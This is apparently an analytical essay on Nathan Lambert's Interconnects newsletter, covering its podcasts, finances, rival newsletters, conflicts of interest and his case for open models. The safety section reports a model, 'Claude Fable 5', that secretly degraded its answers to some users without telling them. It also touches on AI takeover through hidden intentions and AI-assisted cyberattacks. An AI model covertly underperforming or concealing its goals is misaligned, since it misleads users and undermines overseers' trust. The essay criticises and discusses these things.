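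The first five or so essays got hundreds of views on YouTube and just over 50 podcast listens, about 1% of the traffic on Substack. Lambert was still excited, and thought he was one or two viral videos away from ending 2024 with more subscribers on YouTube than on Substack. He ended the year with about 1,000 on YouTube and 20,000 on Substack.

The voice had problems too. In the notes to a 29 January episode, Interconnects warned that some of the audio was "a little wonky", and Lambert said he was fixing small pronunciation errors every week, including in the names of some months. He hoped a clone trained on studio recordings might be almost indistinguishable from the real voice.

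By the end of 2024, Lambert was reading the essays aloud himself, having probably switched in September. In Interconnects' list of that year's posts, most earlier recordings have the same title as the essay, but those from *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* onwards are labelled "Voiceover". He mentioned the change in his 2024 review but didn't explain it. He came closer to giving a reason in June 2026, when he wrote that a raw, personal style would do well as AI-generated media multiplied, and that many of his most loyal readers listened to the voiceovers. He may have found this justification afterwards, though it does make sense that people who want one researcher's unpolished opinions would like to hear them in that researcher's voice.

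Lambert released a 20-minute recording of the R1 essay the day he published it, according to the episode listing for *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. All his essays and model reviews now come with a voiceover. His feed, which also carries the interviews, had 171 episodes in early December 2026.

Lambert has come to use YouTube for visual material. When he published three recent talks in November 2026, he kept them out of the podcast feed because they relied on slides. He plans to put more of his teaching, including lectures on reinforcement learning, only on YouTube.

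### Interviews and The Retort

Lambert's first interview for the newsletter, in December 2023, was with Tri Dao and Michael Poli of the company Together. They discussed state-space models, an alternative to the Transformer design used in nearly all large language models. The subject was new to Lambert, and he cited that week's essay and interview as an example of work that could easily take more than ten hours, while a post on something he knew well might take three. In his review that month, he asked readers whether he should do more interviews.

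Lambert did ten interviews in 2024, with guests including Dean Ball on AI policy, Arvind Narayanan on AI hype and Ross Taylor on reasoning. He did only four in 2025. The last, with the Chinese company Ant Group in November, opened a series on organizations that build open models, and in early 2026 he talked to Arcee AI and to Bryan Catanzaro of Nvidia, according to the list in Interconnects' *Interviews*.

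Around the middle of 2026, Lambert stopped calling these episodes interviews. The June episode with Finbarr Timbers, a former Ai2 colleague, has the word in quotation marks, and the next numbered episode, in September, is "Podcast #19". Lambert told Timbers that people criticized him for interrupting his guests too much, and that he was "not a good interviewer" but was there to entertain. He wondered whether Timbers was his first returning guest, but Taylor had returned in July 2025 and Ball in March 2026.

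In 2023, Lambert and Tom Gilbert, a researcher in AI ethics, launched The Retort, a separate podcast with looser conversations. Lambert thought it complemented his writing because it addressed the biggest issues in AI and could return to hard questions. In January 2025, he recommended an episode to readers in which they discussed whether AI is a science in the sense used by Thomas Kuhn, the philosopher who argued that sciences develop through shared frameworks and occasional revolutions.

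### The Artifacts Log and Florian Brand

In 2023 Lambert ended his posts with links, new models and news about his other work. In 2024 he moved the links and models into a separate series, the Artifacts Log, which he planned to publish monthly. He thought the models and datasets people released, or failed to release, were a good sign of where attention in AI was going, and that nobody else was covering them in this way. He published five installments that year and blamed the gaps on "truly crazily busy weeks at work".

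Interconnects published eleven roundups in 2025. By then Lambert had help from Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect and is listed in a newsletter directory as a co-author of Interconnects. In his 2025 review, Lambert calls the roundups "our" work. Brand has said that before R1 he spent a lot of time examining the licences of open models, which set out who may use them and for what. The roundups are now among the benefits of a paid subscription.

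Brand and Lambert first recorded an episode together for the Interconnects feed in July 2026, to discuss a busy period for Chinese open models. They recorded another in October. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (2026), Lambert said they wanted to discuss the week's "messy trade-offs" while they were still learning about cybersecurity themselves. They asked for questions and said they planned to record more.

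By 2 December Lambert and Brand were podcasting once a month, as Lambert (2026) told subscribers in *Podcast #21*. The episodes are quick reactions to current arguments and much less formal than the interviews. Early in that episode, Lambert asked Brand how far Amazon's new open model, Ergo, was behind the best closed ones, measured by the age of the closed model it had just overtaken. Brand guessed four to five months, and the answer was six. Lambert thought this could be an important change, because American open models had usually been eight or nine months behind and Chinese ones four to six. He took the figures from a dashboard that Interconnects now runs to track open models. He was also pushing for better microphones and cameras for both of them.

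## Its place among AI newsletters and the choice not to go full-time

In the first half of 2026, Lambert considered making Interconnects his full-time job. He was leaving Ai2, he had nearly 70,000 subscribers, and SemiAnalysis and Stratechery had already shown that a newsletter could be a full-time business. By mid-June he had decided against it. He explained why in *State of the blog, mid-2026*, an Interconnects post published about two weeks after he left Ai2.

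### The June 2026 decision

Lambert chose not to write full-time mainly because he didn't think writing would be enough. He wants to build an open ecosystem for AI models and a movement for open science at the frontier, and very few people work on either. He doubted he could influence such small fields with only commentary, analysis and research products. He still calls full-time writing "one of my dreams" and expects to get to it in a few years.

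After a wide job search, he also reported that few companies were excited about him continuing the newsletter, and he said he doesn't do well with having a boss. Since October he has run his own non-profit, which avoids both problems.

Lambert may have another reason, which he doesn't give. On the newsletter's home page, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recommends it as commentary "from a guy whose day job is actually training AI models". If Lambert gave up that job, the newsletter would slowly lose what sets it apart. Ben Thompson of Stratechery doesn't have this problem because he is an analyst by trade.

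### What subscriptions could bring in

About 900 of the 70,000 subscribers, or 1.3%, were paying in June. Sidestack's *Interconnects*, a directory listing probably from 2025, when the newsletter had about 33,000 free subscribers, gives the price as $15 a month or $150 a year. If Lambert hasn't changed the price since, 900 subscribers would bring in at most $162,000 a year, with everyone paying monthly and nobody cancelling, or $135,000 with everyone paying annually. Substack keeps 10% of that, card companies take a small additional fee, and Lambert gives groups discounts of 10% to 25%.

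This would be a good salary in most fields, but he doesn't seem to have been drawing one. He set up a company, Interconnects AI, LLC, in January 2025, and says he has put everything it earned, and more, back into the business. By June 2026 its bank balance had been around $0 for months. According to Interconnects' page for new readers, subscriptions pay for a small team that handles operations and for trials of AI products, which cost hundreds of dollars a month. The trials are unlikely to exceed about $12,000 a year, so most of the money probably goes to the team. Lambert called going full-time "a pretty risky financial proposition", and it would have been, particularly since new PhDs in his field could get packages of nearly $850,000, as he had reported in 2023.

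I think the order he gives for his reasons is right, though. Someone who mainly wanted money would have joined a frontier lab, which he says would have been much simpler for him and his family.

He did start running the newsletter more like a business. He set a goal of 1,000 paid subscribers, which earns a badge on Substack, though he called the goal very arbitrary. If the share of subscribers who paid stayed the same, he would reach it at about 78,000 total subscribers, some time that summer. He said he would restrict slightly more essays to paying subscribers and hold more small events. According to his list of posts, in November he also published the first of a series of research notes for paying subscribers, on the size of the open-model economy.

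Lambert now lets only paying subscribers comment on Interconnects, because popular posts had been attracting a flood of poor comments, many of them obviously written by AI. He would have preferred to allow comments from anyone who pays for any Substack newsletter, but the platform has no such setting. The drawback is that almost 99% of his subscribers can't publicly disagree with him under his posts.

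The restrictions are also in tension with his aim of informing the public. Lambert argued in June that revenue is the only reliable measure of the newsletter's influence. A month later he published an urgent warning about the regulation of open models and put the end behind the paywall.

### Other AI newsletters

Interconnects has plenty of company, but the authors of the best-known AI newsletters earn their living in very different ways.

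| Newsletter | Author | Main subject | Income from the newsletter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnects | Nathan Lambert, director of a research non-profit | Training methods, open models, policy | Subscriptions |
| Import AI | Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | New research and policy | None; free to read |
| Ahead of AI | Sebastian Raschka, independent researcher | Research papers and techniques | Subscriptions |
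| SemiAnalysis | Dylan Patel and a staff of analysts | Chips and data centres | Subscriptions and research for businesses |
| Understanding AI | Timothy B. Lee, journalist | Explanations for general readers | Subscriptions |
| ChinaTalk | Jordan Schneider, policy analyst | Chinese technology and US policy | Subscriptions and podcast advertising |

Clark is the only other author in the table who works full-time for an organization that does AI research. He does not need subscription income, but he writes as an executive of one of the companies he covers. Lambert is freer to criticize the leading laboratories but knows less about what goes on inside them.

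Raschka works full-time as an independent researcher with a newsletter, an option Lambert turned down. His newsletter reached 200,000 subscribers in July 2026, two and a half times as many as Interconnects had that August. In *200,000 Subscribers*, he thanked paying readers for making his work possible. If 1.3% of his subscribers pay, as at Interconnects, he has about 2,600 paying readers. He also sells books. A technical newsletter can evidently support its author, but Interconnects would probably have to grow a good deal before it could support Lambert.

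Schneider's newsletter, *ChinaTalk*, is closer in size to Interconnects. An old, undated listing on Sidestack gives it 39,000 free subscribers and a price of $30 a month or $150 a year. Paying subscribers get the podcast without advertisements, a benefit Lambert couldn't offer because he doesn't run any.

Other writers have avoided the paywall. In *Subscribe to my sponsors-only monthly newsletter*, Willison (2025) explained that he had never liked charging for his work and would instead ask $10 a month for a digest of highlights, which he summed up as "pay me to send you less". The technology writer Jasmine Sun tells her readers that she combines paid subscriptions with grants, including one from Emergent Ventures. Either method might suit Lambert's public aims better than restricting more essays. But grants would add new funders, and he is trying to build an income that could support him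 later.

### The SAIL bundle

Lambert's other source of subscription income is SAIL, the Substack Artificial Intelligence Library, which he launched with other writers in 2025. It sells companies a single subscription to at least nine newsletters. The members include Raschka, Lee, Schneider and Sun, as well as Azeem Azhar of Exponential View and Kevin Xu of Interconnected, a newsletter about the US and Asia.

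A seat costs $32 a month or $320 a year, according to SAIL's *AI Subscriptions for Teams*, with a minimum of 20 seats, so the smallest annual order is $6,400. Buying all the newsletters separately would cost one person over $2,400 a year. SAIL also tells employers that US tax rules let them spend up to $5,250 a year tax-free on each employee's education, and supplies template documents for claiming this.

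SAIL says all the money goes to the writers but doesn't say how they divide it. With nine equal shares, Lambert would get about $36 a year for each seat, so he would need more than four seats to match one reader paying $150. The bundle makes sense for him only if it reaches people who would never have subscribed on their own, which is also how SAIL pitches it to prospective members. Members keep full control of what they publish.

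The nine newsletters have a combined 1.08 million subscribers, an average of 120,000. Many people presumably subscribe to several, so the number of distinct subscribers is smaller. Interconnects, with 80,000, is well below the average. Its readers are unusually specialized, and Lambert has said he would rather protect that audience than look for a bigger one.

### Safety and the case for open models

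Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Lambert mostly approaches it through post-training. In 2024 he proposed regulating AI through Model Specs, documents in which companies set out how their models should behave, and in that year's review on Interconnects he called this his most insightful policy idea of the year. In 2025 he wrote about chatbots that flatter their users, and about how large-scale reinforcement learning had changed the kinds of things OpenAI's o3 made up. After AI models under development carried out a series of cyberattacks in summer 2026, he turned to incentives in *Lessons from the hacks* (Lambert, 2026), arguing that companies under pressure to keep growing, and the government overseeing them, were poorly suited to such a fast transition.

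Lambert's position on open models has been fairly steady. At the end of 2024, he thought the benefits of more openness outweighed the risks. He could hold this view without believing that every future model should be open.

Lambert gained a new argument in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of its most powerful class of models. Fable had filters for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). When a filter caught a request, a weaker model answered it and Anthropic told the user. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic instead reduced Fable's effectiveness without telling the user. Its methods included rewriting the prompt, fine-tuning a small part of the model, and adding "steering vectors", which push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction.

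Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up developers with weaker safeguards than its own. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reported that Anthropic had also suggested around then that the world should have the option of slowing AI development, though it would not pause alone.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert accepted the visible filters as consistent and within Anthropic's rights, though frustrating. He objected to the hidden ones, writing that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned AI". A researcher who got bad advice about training code could not have known whether Fable had made a mistake or Anthropic had interfered. Lambert asked why these requests didn't get a visible filter too, and by 11 June Anthropic had given them one. In a note at the top of the essay, he praised the quick change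 but thought it had not fully restored trust.

Lambert then argues more broadly that no private company will be left in sole control of such a powerful technology. He took Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense earlier that year as a sign that the government will eventually want either to control AI itself or to have it open. He concludes that an open ecosystem is far safer. I find the complaint about hidden filters convincing, but not this conclusion. Governments could also regulate several competing closed companies, as they do with banks and airlines. And Anthropic was able to correct its mistake within days because it still controlled the model, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

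Lambert's best reply is that if the United States banned powerful open models and China did not, criminals could still get them, and only law-abiding users would lose out. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) wrote that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that the world wasn't close to one. This is a good argument against a national ban, but a weaker defence of any particular company's decision to release a model, because each release adds to what criminals can download.

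Lambert came closest to changing his mind about open models over the risk of hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company let only selected partners use it. Critics of open models warned about what would happen when anyone could download an equivalent. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. In the Interconnects post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, Lambert admitted that this danger was more concrete than the hypothetical ones raised about GPT-4.

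By autumn he thought the critics had been wrong. He judged that the open Chinese model GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, and more than a month later there was little public sign of new harm. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos itself had been released openly in April. A run of serious vulnerabilities then emerged, which people called "Black October". It included one in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web.

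On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent period, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without exaggerating. He still expected well-funded companies to adopt open models for defence faster than most attackers would adopt them. He also argued that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack, citing an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. The example seems to me to support his critics more than him, because getting people to visit the page, which an attacker would still have to do, is hardly an obstacle.

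The harder objection is about AI takeover. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* separates harms that society can wait to see from those it can't. Criminals who hack people with open models do visible damage, and governments can respond to it. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover would hide its intentions until it was ready, so waiting for proof would be foolish, and quiet months after the release of GLM-5.3 don't answer the objection.

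Lambert's answer to the takeover objection is probably the title of his 9 October essay, *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. If he is right, the objection is much weaker, but if not, evidence about hacking won't be enough to justify releasing every model openly.

### Readers in Washington and in the field

The clearest sign of Interconnects' political influence is still its citation in the House AI task force's 2024 report. The citation suggests that someone working on the report found the newsletter useful, but long reports cite many sources, and this one may not have changed any recommendation. In September 2026, Lambert published an expanded version of testimony he had prepared for Congress on the balance of power in open models.

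He has had less success reaching the general public. In June 2026 he and Xu wrote an op-ed for non-technical readers and offered it to many media outlets. All of them declined, so the two published it on Interconnects as *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They argued that openness makes AI safer because more engineers can find and fix faults. The comparison with ordinary open-source software is limited, since nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads source code. Willison had made a related point in May 2025, when he recommended one of Lambert's essays on Chinese models. He noted that without the training data, a user can't rule out that an open model would put security holes in the code it writes.

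Specialists do quote Lambert. In July 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited his view of distillation in a discussion of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It named him alongside Dean Ball, a policy writer who had by then joined OpenAI.

The endorsements on Interconnects' own pages are weaker evidence, because Lambert chose them. Of the three on the home page, two come from Sun and Lee, who sell subscriptions with him through SAIL, and the third is from Ball, a repeat guest on his podcast. All three may be sincere, but they are colleagues. A recommendation from John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and led the work on ChatGPT, counts for more. He called Interconnects the best blog on RLHF and said he had recommended it in his talks.

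### Paid advice and independence

Lambert sees himself as an independent voice in a field where few people are both free to write and free of "extreme financial conflicts of interest". According to his disclosures, he invests only in index funds, doesn't buy stakes in start-ups in his field, and takes no advertising. The venture-capital firm Tola Capital paid him for advice in 2024. He also belongs to a referral scheme run by ElevenLabs, a synthetic-speech company, which he says currently earns him nothing.

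Since June 2026, Lambert has also been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, an American company that builds open models, and to Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. He announced both agreements in the same post as his decision not to go full-time, and said he would happily quit if he felt he couldn't speak his mind. He said he took the work to learn how frontier laboratories do post-training. He doesn't disclose the fees, so readers can't compare them with what subscribers pay.

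Lambert's larger interest in the subject comes from his work rather than from money in the usual sense. He has spent his career on open models, runs a non-profit that studies them and campaigns for more of them. He accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules to protect its own business. The accusation has some merit, since closed laboratories do stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models, as Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). But the same suspicion applies to Lambert. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complained that self-interest on all sides had taken over the debate and kept it shallow.

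The Arcee agreement worries me less than it would if Lambert hadn't already admired the company. When he interviewed its leaders for Interconnects in January 2026, he introduced them as friends and called their approach to making money from open models the most realistic he had seen. They told him they had spent $20 million on their whole line of models, including the new Trinity Large. The fee can't have influenced praise he published five months before the agreement. He also opposes banning Chinese open models, although a ban would remove most of Arcee's strongest competitors. Still, Arcee has been paying him as an adviser since June, so he has had a conflict of interest when writing about it since then.

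Mercor is the more difficult case. It and three other American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data to Chinese AI laboratories, including ready-made practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to a ChinaTalk article listed by Reletter, a newsletter directory. In their podcast of 2 December, Lambert and Brand spent about eight minutes on whether American data companies should sell to China. Mercor, one of Lambert's clients, has a great deal of money at stake in that question. His written disclosure is at the bottom of a web page that few podcast listeners will open, so he needs to disclose the relationship aloud when he discusses a subject like this.
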